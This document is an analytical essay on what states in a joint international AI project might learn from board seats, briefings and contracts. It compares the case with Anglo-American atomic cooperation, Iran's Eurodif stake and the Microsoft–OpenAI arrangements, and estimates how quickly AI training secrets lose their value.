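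In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces their agreement in full. The committee was to agree the programme of work in the United States and Britain, keep every section of the project under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes about the agreement.

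Under the agreement, committee members and their "immediate technical advisers" would exchange information fully on all sections of the project. Scientists would exchange information fully only with people working on the same section. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would arrange exchanges case by case, with the committee's approval, where these would help to finish the bomb sooner.

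The committee's members formally had wider access than almost any scientist, but the two British members were a field marshal and a politician, who could have done little with a reactor design. This right of access was much more useful to their advisers. James Chadwick, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who led the British scientists in America, was among those who attended meetings by invitation.

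The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from the autumn of 1945 illustrate what members could infer. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, announced that Britain would set up a research establishment with a pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. George Harrison, an American official, at once assumed that Britain would want a larger share of the uranium. Chadwick replied that it was too early to discuss that. In this case the host was learning about the participant, since Harrison had inferred a likely change in Britain's needs from a brief announcement.

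In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" and agreed to keep the committee. The British members soon complained that they were not getting what their own programme needed. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, President Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help Britain build a plutonium reactor. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it a crime to give restricted nuclear information to any foreign country, including Britain.

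Britain still had its seats on the Combined Policy Committee, but the committee seems not to have met between February and December 1947. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) records that the American chairman regretted the "long interruption" and proposed talks on sharing information within the limits of the new law. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave him radiation safety and chemical extraction processes as examples. The following month the three governments agreed on nine areas of exchange, and Arneson says the United States was stricter about them in practice than Britain would have liked.

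The seats were more useful as a source of bargaining power. From July 1946 Britain received half of all newly allocated uranium ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. That shortage was a major reason Washington reopened the talks. Under the 1948 arrangement, most of the ore went to the United States and Britain ran down its stocks. Once the Americans had the ore, they had less reason to be generous. In October 1949 a minister could still tell Parliament that the committee "meets periodically in Washington" (Hansard, 1949). A few months later, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs as a spy ended any small prospect of a joint programme.

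Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who signed the committee's minutes as one of its secretaries in 1947, was also spying for Moscow, and he fled to the Soviet Union in 1951. That June, the Foreign Secretary told Parliament that Maclean had dealt with the political side of atomic energy and had seen no confidential technical information (Hansard, 1951). The government had an obvious motive to play down the damage, and it dated his atomic work from January 1947, while Brown dates it from 1944. But the statement fits the December 1947 agenda, which was mostly about ore, law and publicity. Maclean could have told Moscow that the Americans urgently wanted more uranium, which is valuable intelligence about a rival's plans but would not help anyone design a bomb.

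Britain's scientists brought home much more. Rudolf Peierls led a theoretical group at Los Alamos working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes a later director of Los Alamos as saying that the British had supplied most of the laboratory's experience in theoretical hydrodynamics, the study of how materials flow under such forces. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, notes that the project's official history was far less complimentary about the British contribution. Either way, Peierls and his colleagues learned to do the calculations by doing them.

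William Penney, another British scientist at Los Alamos, was one of the five who made the main decisions about the direction of the work there. In May 1947 the government asked him to lead the British bomb programme. By 1 July he had written a description of the American plutonium bomb, a list of the tasks needed to copy it and a list of open questions. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb* compares the level of detail to that of the information Fuchs had given the Soviets. James Tuck, who had worked on the bomb's shaped explosive charges, wrote a far more technical account, known as "Tuck's Bible", which has never been made public.

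A younger physicist, Anthony French, attended a course on neutron physics that Enrico Fermi taught at Los Alamos in late 1945. The United States released the first part of another student's notes in 1946 but kept the part on chain reactions secret until 1962. Esposito (2008), in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*, found French's notes among Chadwick's papers. French had written them up in England by June 1947, and they were most detailed on chain reactions, the part the United States was trying to keep secret. Esposito thinks the notes helped to launch the British programme, though he concedes that nobody has traced a direct effect.

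Congress could stop new information from reaching Britain, but these men kept what they already knew. Their knowledge was incomplete, though. Dennis points out that British designers worried that their weapon might arm itself in flight and ended up with a slightly different device. The Quebec Agreement had given Britain the least help with large plants, and for these Britain drew on a working partnership with Canada. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution*, describes a successful Canadian pilot plant for separating plutonium and counts Canadian plutonium as essential to the first British test.

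The comparison between board seats and scientists is uneven, because the scientists had worked full time in a crash programme and the post-war committee hardly met. It is also unknown how much the members' technical advisers passed on to London during the war. Still, British officials sat on the governing body for years and complained that they could not get the information they needed, so a seat alone evidently did not supply contributory expertise. The case is weaker evidence that boards pass on search-narrowing information, because the surviving minutes show members learning about each other's plans and shortages but not about which technical approaches had failed.

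### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran later bought a share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, but got no enrichment technology from it. France founded Eurodif in 1973 with several European partners to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of fine membranes. When Sweden withdrew, its 10% share passed to Iran, which held it through a 40% stake in Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant.

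In return Iran was to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium. The partners were buying fuel, and France kept the diffusion technology to itself. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled its purchases and demanded its money back, which led to years of litigation. The two countries settled in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, and Iran remained an indirect shareholder with no right to any of the uranium. When Iran began enriching uranium, it used centrifuges, a different technology that it had developed with help from A.Q. Khan's network.

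Pakistan owned no part of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium with centrifuges. But Khan had worked on Urenco's technology in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Dennis, relying on news reports, traces Pakistan's knowledge of enrichment to that job. On that account, Pakistan learned more from one employee than the owner of a tenth of a rival company learned from its stake.

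Eurodif shows that a contract can separate ownership from access to the technology. But the plant opened in the year of the Iranian revolution, and Iran was hardly ever a normal partner, so the case can't show what an active shareholder might learn at meetings.

### Foreign investors in American start-ups

Single cases like these cannot show what usually happens. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020), in *Fencing off Silicon Valley*, looked for a general pattern in corporate venture capital, the stakes that established companies buy in young ones. Such investors cause worry partly because they may get to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

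The researchers identified 344 foreign companies from 32 countries that invested in 3,560 American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Japanese companies supplied about a quarter of the money. Of the start-ups, 1,842 held at least one patent. To measure the flow of knowledge, the researchers used American patents, which the patent office sorts into classes by technology. They counted how many patents in the start-up's class were applied for from each investor's country, and how often those patents cited earlier ones in that class.

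They then compared each class with a similar one in which the same country had never invested, using an equation of this form:

ln(1 + y) = β<sub>1</sub> × Post + β<sub>2</sub> × Post × Treated + α + η.

y is the country's number of patents in a class in a given year. Post is 1 from the year of the first investment and 0 before it, and Treated is 1 only for the start-up's class. The terms α and η account for lasting differences between classes and for changes that affect every class in the same year. The main estimate is β<sub>2</sub>, the extra growth in the class where the country invested.

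The main estimate was 0.171, which the researchers describe as a rise in patents of about 17%, though the exact figure is nearer 19% because the equation uses logarithms. If patents in the comparison class went from 100 to 110 a year, those in the start-up's class would go from 100 to about 130. Citations rose by 31% on the same measure. Both effects were much larger in fields that draw heavily on academic research, where outsiders presumably find it harder to catch up by reading. The rise in patents was 49% for Chinese investors, but that figure comes from a small number of recent deals.

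The investing companies themselves also became nearly twice as likely to cite the start-up's patents in any given year. This part of the study had no comparison group.

A breakthrough might instead have made a field attractive, so that foreign companies both invested in it and did more research of their own. They would then have patented more even if the start-ups had taught them nothing. To check this, Akcigit and colleagues compared the same technology in a similar country that had not invested, and got similar results. They also found no difference between the two classes in the five years before the investment, but this offers limited reassurance because they had picked the comparison classes for having similar patents and citations in those years. A company might also have bought a stake as the first step in an expansion it had already planned. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) state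 in a later summary, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, that the findings are correlations.

Even if the investments did cause the rise, the study cannot show that board seats did, because it did not separate investors with a board observer from those who only got a yearly report. Some investors probably learned through joint projects or supply contracts. Patents are also a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because they are written documents. A company that cites a start-up's patent knows that the invention exists and where it matters, which is closer to information that narrows a search than to skill. The results therefore fit the idea that investors learn where to look.

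The study also includes a theoretical model of the host's trade-off. Foreign money lets start-ups pursue ideas that nobody at home would fund, but the knowledge that leaks abroad may create a military threat. When the researchers set the cost of that threat at 1.6% of American GDP, roughly what the country spent on nuclear arms after the war, the best policy was to halve the barriers to foreign investment. At 2.3%, the best policy was to raise them. Because such a small change in the assumed cost reverses the result, the model is more useful for identifying what a host has to weigh than for choosing a policy.

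### Why American law reviews a seat

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Until 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. An investor with 3% of the shares and a board seat did not have control, so the committee could not review the investment, even though the investor might see every board paper.

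A 2018 act closed this gap. CFIUS can now review a small stake in a company that works with critical technologies if the stake gives the investor access to important nonpublic technical information. It can also review a small stake that comes with a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate someone to either, or with a role in substantive decisions about the technology beyond voting shares.

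The law treats a board observer like a full director because an observer can hear the discussions without having a vote. It lists technical access separately because an investor can get that without a seat, for instance through regular calls with the engineers. It also covers seats that carry no stated right to technical information, presumably because directors tend to hear some anyway. After reviewing a deal, CFIUS can approve it on condition that the investor stays out of certain meetings.

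The rules do not count financial information about a company's performance as technical information. That makes sense for most businesses, but the two are harder to separate in AI, where computing is often the largest expense and a spending plan can reveal the size of the next training run. The rules might not apply to a joint project, since a state could get its board seat by treaty without investing in an American company. The host would then have to write its own rules.

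Congress acted on reports of particular cases and on the judgment of defence and intelligence officials. Nobody had measured how much board observers learn, and the later venture capital study didn't measure it either.

### Microsoft's seat and Microsoft's contract

Microsoft has had both a contract for OpenAI's technology and a place at its board meetings. By late 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and the board gave it almost no warning before dismissing Sam Altman that November. When Altman returned a few days later, OpenAI agreed to let Microsoft send a non-voting observer.

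Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining ties between the two companies. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and the role was no longer necessary. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Neither company has published what the observer heard. Microsoft continued to sell products built on OpenAI's models because its right to do so came from the contract.

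The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 show how much more a contract can give. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The research rights were to last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. Model weights, architecture and the code for fine-tuning did not count as research, so Microsoft had rights to those until 2032. The host in the opening case would refuse to give its participants any of these.

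OpenAI agreed to share its methods for a shorter time than its models. That fits RAND's point that methods remain useful for later models.

Even an express right to know-how does not guarantee receiving it. According to 2024 press reports, Microsoft's head of AI complained to OpenAI's staff that they were not handing over new technology quickly enough. In August 2025, Microsoft's AI division previewed the first large model it had trained entirely by itself, which was not as good as OpenAI's best. The methods may have been hard to use without the people who invented them. But the gap may owe more to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until the October terms.

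The holder of an express right can point to what is missing and demand it, whereas a director can only ask questions and hope for full answers. But the right has to be worded specifically. Britain had a signed promise of "full and effective cooperation", and Truman could still deny that it covered the design of a reactor. A participant that wants know-how should therefore get the treaty to name the methods it may see and the staff who will explain them. A host that means to offer only a board seat would be wise to put that in writing too, before the participant pays in the expectation of more.

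## What the receiving state can do with what it learns

A treaty can oblige the host to explain a method, but the participant's own people have to make it work. Whether they can depends on their absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines this for companies as the ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that it comes mostly from what the staff already know. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first language.

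On this view, a company's research produces findings and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's findings. The second benefit matters more when the outside knowledge is hard to learn. Anyone can report back the start date of a training run. But if an engineer remarks that a change lowered the error on the training data but hardly helped on new text, only someone who has trained models is likely to know what to ask next.

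The theory is about companies and mainly about knowledge, so it leaves out the chips that a state would also need to use AI know-how. A state's best engineers may work for private developers that compete with one another and tell the government little.

### One briefing, three participants

Suppose three delegations attend the same briefing. The host's engineers say that ten promising changes to a model's design failed on larger models, and that an eleventh halved the computing a run needs. Testing each change properly takes 100,000 chip-hours. The near-peer has its own laboratories and 100,000 chips, another participant has good researchers but only 1,000 chips, and the third has neither. If the tests can be split evenly across the chips, each delegation gains the following from the briefing.

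| | Near-peer | Researchers, few chips | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved by skipping the ten failures | 10 hours | 6 weeks | None |
| Time needed to test the eleventh change | 1 hour | 4 days | Cannot test it |
| Value of the eleventh change, if it works | Like 100,000 extra chips | Like 1,000 extra chips | None yet |

The state with few chips saves the most time, but the near-peer gains far more computing power, which is probably what the host should worry about. The near-peer has the least to learn, since it may already have tried several of the ten changes. But unlike the others, it can compare the host's failures with its own results. If a change that failed for the host worked in the near-peer's laboratory, its engineers know that somebody has made a mistake or that the change depends on another part of the design. The Jeremiah panel thought China had used American warhead secrets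 in much the same way.

The researchers with few chips would understand everything but could use little of it at full scale. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them eight years, or four with the eleventh change. They would do better to apply what they heard to small models, or use it to improve a model that anyone can download.

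Delegates from a state with neither skilled AI staff nor chips would bring home accurate notes that nobody there could use. Renting AI agents could supply some of the missing skill but not the chips. The host still has reason to be careful about what these delegates learn, because a state outside the project that is almost as capable as the host might buy or steal their notes.

### Who goes, and who listens at home

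Much also depends on whom the participant sends. A diplomat can report that a release will probably be delayed and that two board members have fallen out. An administrator who runs the national cluster may know which team at home is stuck on which problem, and therefore who can use a piece of information. Cohen and Levinthal count that awareness as critical knowledge in itself. A working engineer can challenge an unclear answer while the person who gave it is still in the room.

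Companies often rely on a "gatekeeper", Cohen and Levinthal's term for someone who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that one good gatekeeper is not enough, because the colleagues need some background too. It is also hard to predict who will need a given fact in a fast-moving field, so they recommend exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside developments. For example, an expert on training data might not bother to write down a remark about network faults that the hardware team needed.

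A good debriefing would recover some of this. Within a day or two, the delegates could go through the briefing with people from each technical team, while they still remember the hesitations and the number somebody mentioned once. An engineer whose training run has failed may recognise the cause in an answer that meant nothing to the delegate. The delegates should keep what they heard separate from what they inferred.

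Rotating the delegates would give more teams direct contact with the host. Cohen and Levinthal describe how Japanese companies moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years, so that they learned each job properly. They also cite a finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have been together. An engineer who became a permanent delegate could still discuss the host's latest work, but her own practical skill would be several years out of date. Frequent rotation, however, would break up the personal relationships that helped the Glasgow physicists learn from their Russian colleague. A sensible compromise might be two engineers on overlapping two-year terms, each returning to a training team afterwards.

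### Whether foreign help speeds up a programme

Findings on what countries do with nuclear assistance appear to conflict. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

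The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found something similar for aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency's technical cooperation programme gives its members equipment, training and visits from experts, much of it for medicine and farming. Brown and Kaplow sorted the projects by subject and found that states that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to have a nuclear weapons programme. This is useful evidence about a joint AI project because the aid was modest, open and officially peaceful. However, a government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for this kind of aid, so the correlation doesn't prove that the aid led to the programme.

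The political scientist Alexander Montgomery thinks outside help often slows a programme down. He explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that plans and machines usually arrive without the tacit knowledge behind them and depend on factories and suppliers that the receiver lacks. They can also draw a country away from a simpler design it could have built alone.

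Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan's centrifuge. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole the plans, which were incomplete and partly wrong and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine to pursue this one. He cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two on average. Khan's job in the Netherlands did give Pakistan a technology, but perhaps later than its engineers could have built one of their own. The comparison is a little unfair to Khan, because his machine was harder to build than the simple ones.

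Iran and Libya had the same trouble with what they bought from Khan. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing In Proliferation*, found that they and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly. North Korea later did better with help from the same network, so the difference seems to have been in the receiving state. North Korea picked the better of two Pakistani designs and quickly began making the parts at home, probably by 2009.

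Montgomery has also compared programmes statistically, in a chapter called "Stop Helping Me". *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the book containing the chapter, reports his finding that states without assistance succeeded faster than states with it. The reviewer objects that Montgomery counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted, although all three had some wartime knowledge from spies or from taking part in the Allied work. The objection is serious, at least for the Soviet Union and Britain. As Montgomery points out, weak programmes are also the most likely to ask for help, so they might have been slow anyway. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, quotes Montgomery's view that parts from secret suppliers are worse than the cars "sold by your average used car salesman", but delegates at an open briefing should get more reliable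 information.

Foreign help can also cause a country to lose scientists. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, criticises the common assumption that the recipient gains whatever the supplier gives. Yugoslavia received three research reactors and sensitive technology for reprocessing fuel, among other aid, but its nuclear programme still collapsed. Hymans argues that foreign contacts made its scientists more willing to complain or leave. Secret weapons work would have damaged their international reputations, and foreign laboratories knew them well enough to offer them jobs. He expects this to do the most harm in badly managed programmes, and less in countries as large as China or India, which have enough scientists to withstand the loss.

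A participant in an AI project could also lose engineers to the host, possibly including the only person who understands its notes. After several briefings, the host's managers would know which visiting engineers asked the best questions, and American developers pay far more than most governments do.

Both sets of findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow looked mainly at whether states with help were likelier to have a weapons programme, while Montgomery looked at how well and how fast programmes went. Suppose 40 states receive help, 10 start programmes and 4 succeed, after 12 years on average. Of 40 similar states without help, 4 start programmes and 3 succeed, after 8 years on average. In these invented figures, help leads to more programmes and one more success, but the programmes with help take longer and fail more often. Help could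 have this effect by tempting weak states to try.

Training that builds on a country's own work adds to its absorptive capacity, but a finished design can replace work its engineers would have learned from. An AI participant could make Pakistan's mistake by copying a recipe meant for 100,000 chips when it has 1,000. A published recipe for a model suited to 1,000 chips might serve it better than the host's best recipe.

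### How fast know-how ages

A state that has given up frontier training also cannot practise what it hears. Cohen and Levinthal cite psychological research suggesting that people who stop practising one kind of problem before they have reliably learned it carry little over to the next. They also describe an extreme case for companies, called lockout, in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Its staff no longer recognise the developments that should lead it to invest again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. The uninvention argument depends on about two generations passing without any weapons work, but one state can fall behind much sooner if everyone else carries on.

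Facts lose value even if the engineers stay in practice. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and used it to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. The rate was about sixfold a year, which means that reaching a given capability takes a sixth as much computing as it did a year before. If a delegate brings home a secret that halves the computing, general progress provides an equal gain after

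ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years,

or about 4.6 months. By the same method, a tenfold gain is worth about 15 months of progress and a 10% gain only 19 days. An older estimate of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, makes the twofold secret worth 7.6 months.

The calculation assumes that the general progress also reaches the participant. Ho and colleagues measured finished models, many of them from companies that keep their methods secret. If only enough progress reaches the participant to double its efficiency each year, the secret is worth a full year. A joint project could limit what reaches it by employing most of the leading researchers and publishing little, and the host's secrets would then keep their value for longer.

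The secret can also stay useful for longer than 4.6 months. If it still helps when combined with newer methods and nobody else discovers it, the state stays 4.6 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. That advantage ends once somebody publishes the secret or a better method replaces it.

Some of what delegates learn stays useful for longer. If they hear that the host got a method to work where public attempts had failed, their engineers at home know that it is worth persisting with, even after the details have changed. That knowledge keeps its value until the host or someone else demonstrates the result openly.

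Sound judgment about which results to trust probably lasts longer still, because the reasons small trials mislead people change less than the methods do. But delegates can't pick up much of it in briefings. To keep the judgment it already has, a state would need its engineers to keep predicting the results of real training jobs and checking their predictions, even if only on the smaller models the agreement allows.

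Personal contacts may be the most durable gain. After two years, a delegate may know which of the host's engineers solved the hard problems and which might like to leave. If her country resumes training, she can approach the right people directly instead of advertising. But Cohen and Levinthal report that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in, because much of what they need to know is particular to the organisation. They also need competent colleagues who are already there, so a state that had dismissed its whole team could not simply hire a new one.

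### Resuming after leaving the agreement

Suppose the state with 1,000 chips leaves after two years and wants to match the best model from the time it joined. That model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which would have taken the state's chips eight years. The table shows how long the training would take now, with and without a secret that doubles training efficiency and still works alongside the newer methods.

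| Yearly efficiency gain that reaches the state | Operations needed after two years | Length of run | Length with the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 days | 40 days |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 320 days | 160 days |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 years | 1 year |

At the sixfold rate, general progress has shortened the run by nearly eight years, and the secret shortens it by another six weeks. In the bottom row, the secret saves a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with sixfold progress in methods a year, that would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $1.6 million in two years.

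The length of the run is only part of the delay. A near-peer that had kept its cluster and trained permitted models throughout could probably begin within months. If the state with few chips had let its team disperse, it would first have to rehire people, repeat small trials and find the faults in its software, which could easily take longer than the 80 days. The state with neither would still have to buy chips and recruit engineers. Its eight sets of notes would save it little of that time, and the oldest would describe methods from two years earlier.

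All of these states would match an old model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so two years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. To match the host's current model, a state would need much more computing power, or methods the host had not explained.

A state might not even have to leave, since every run in the table is far below the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in Forethought's draft treaty. After one year of sixfold progress, a run just under the limit could do what used to take 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Governments that want to keep resumption slow would therefore have to lower the limit as methods improve and track each state's chips and working training teams. Restricting what delegates hear would add weeks or months to the delay if methods spread freely, and perhaps a year or more if they don't.
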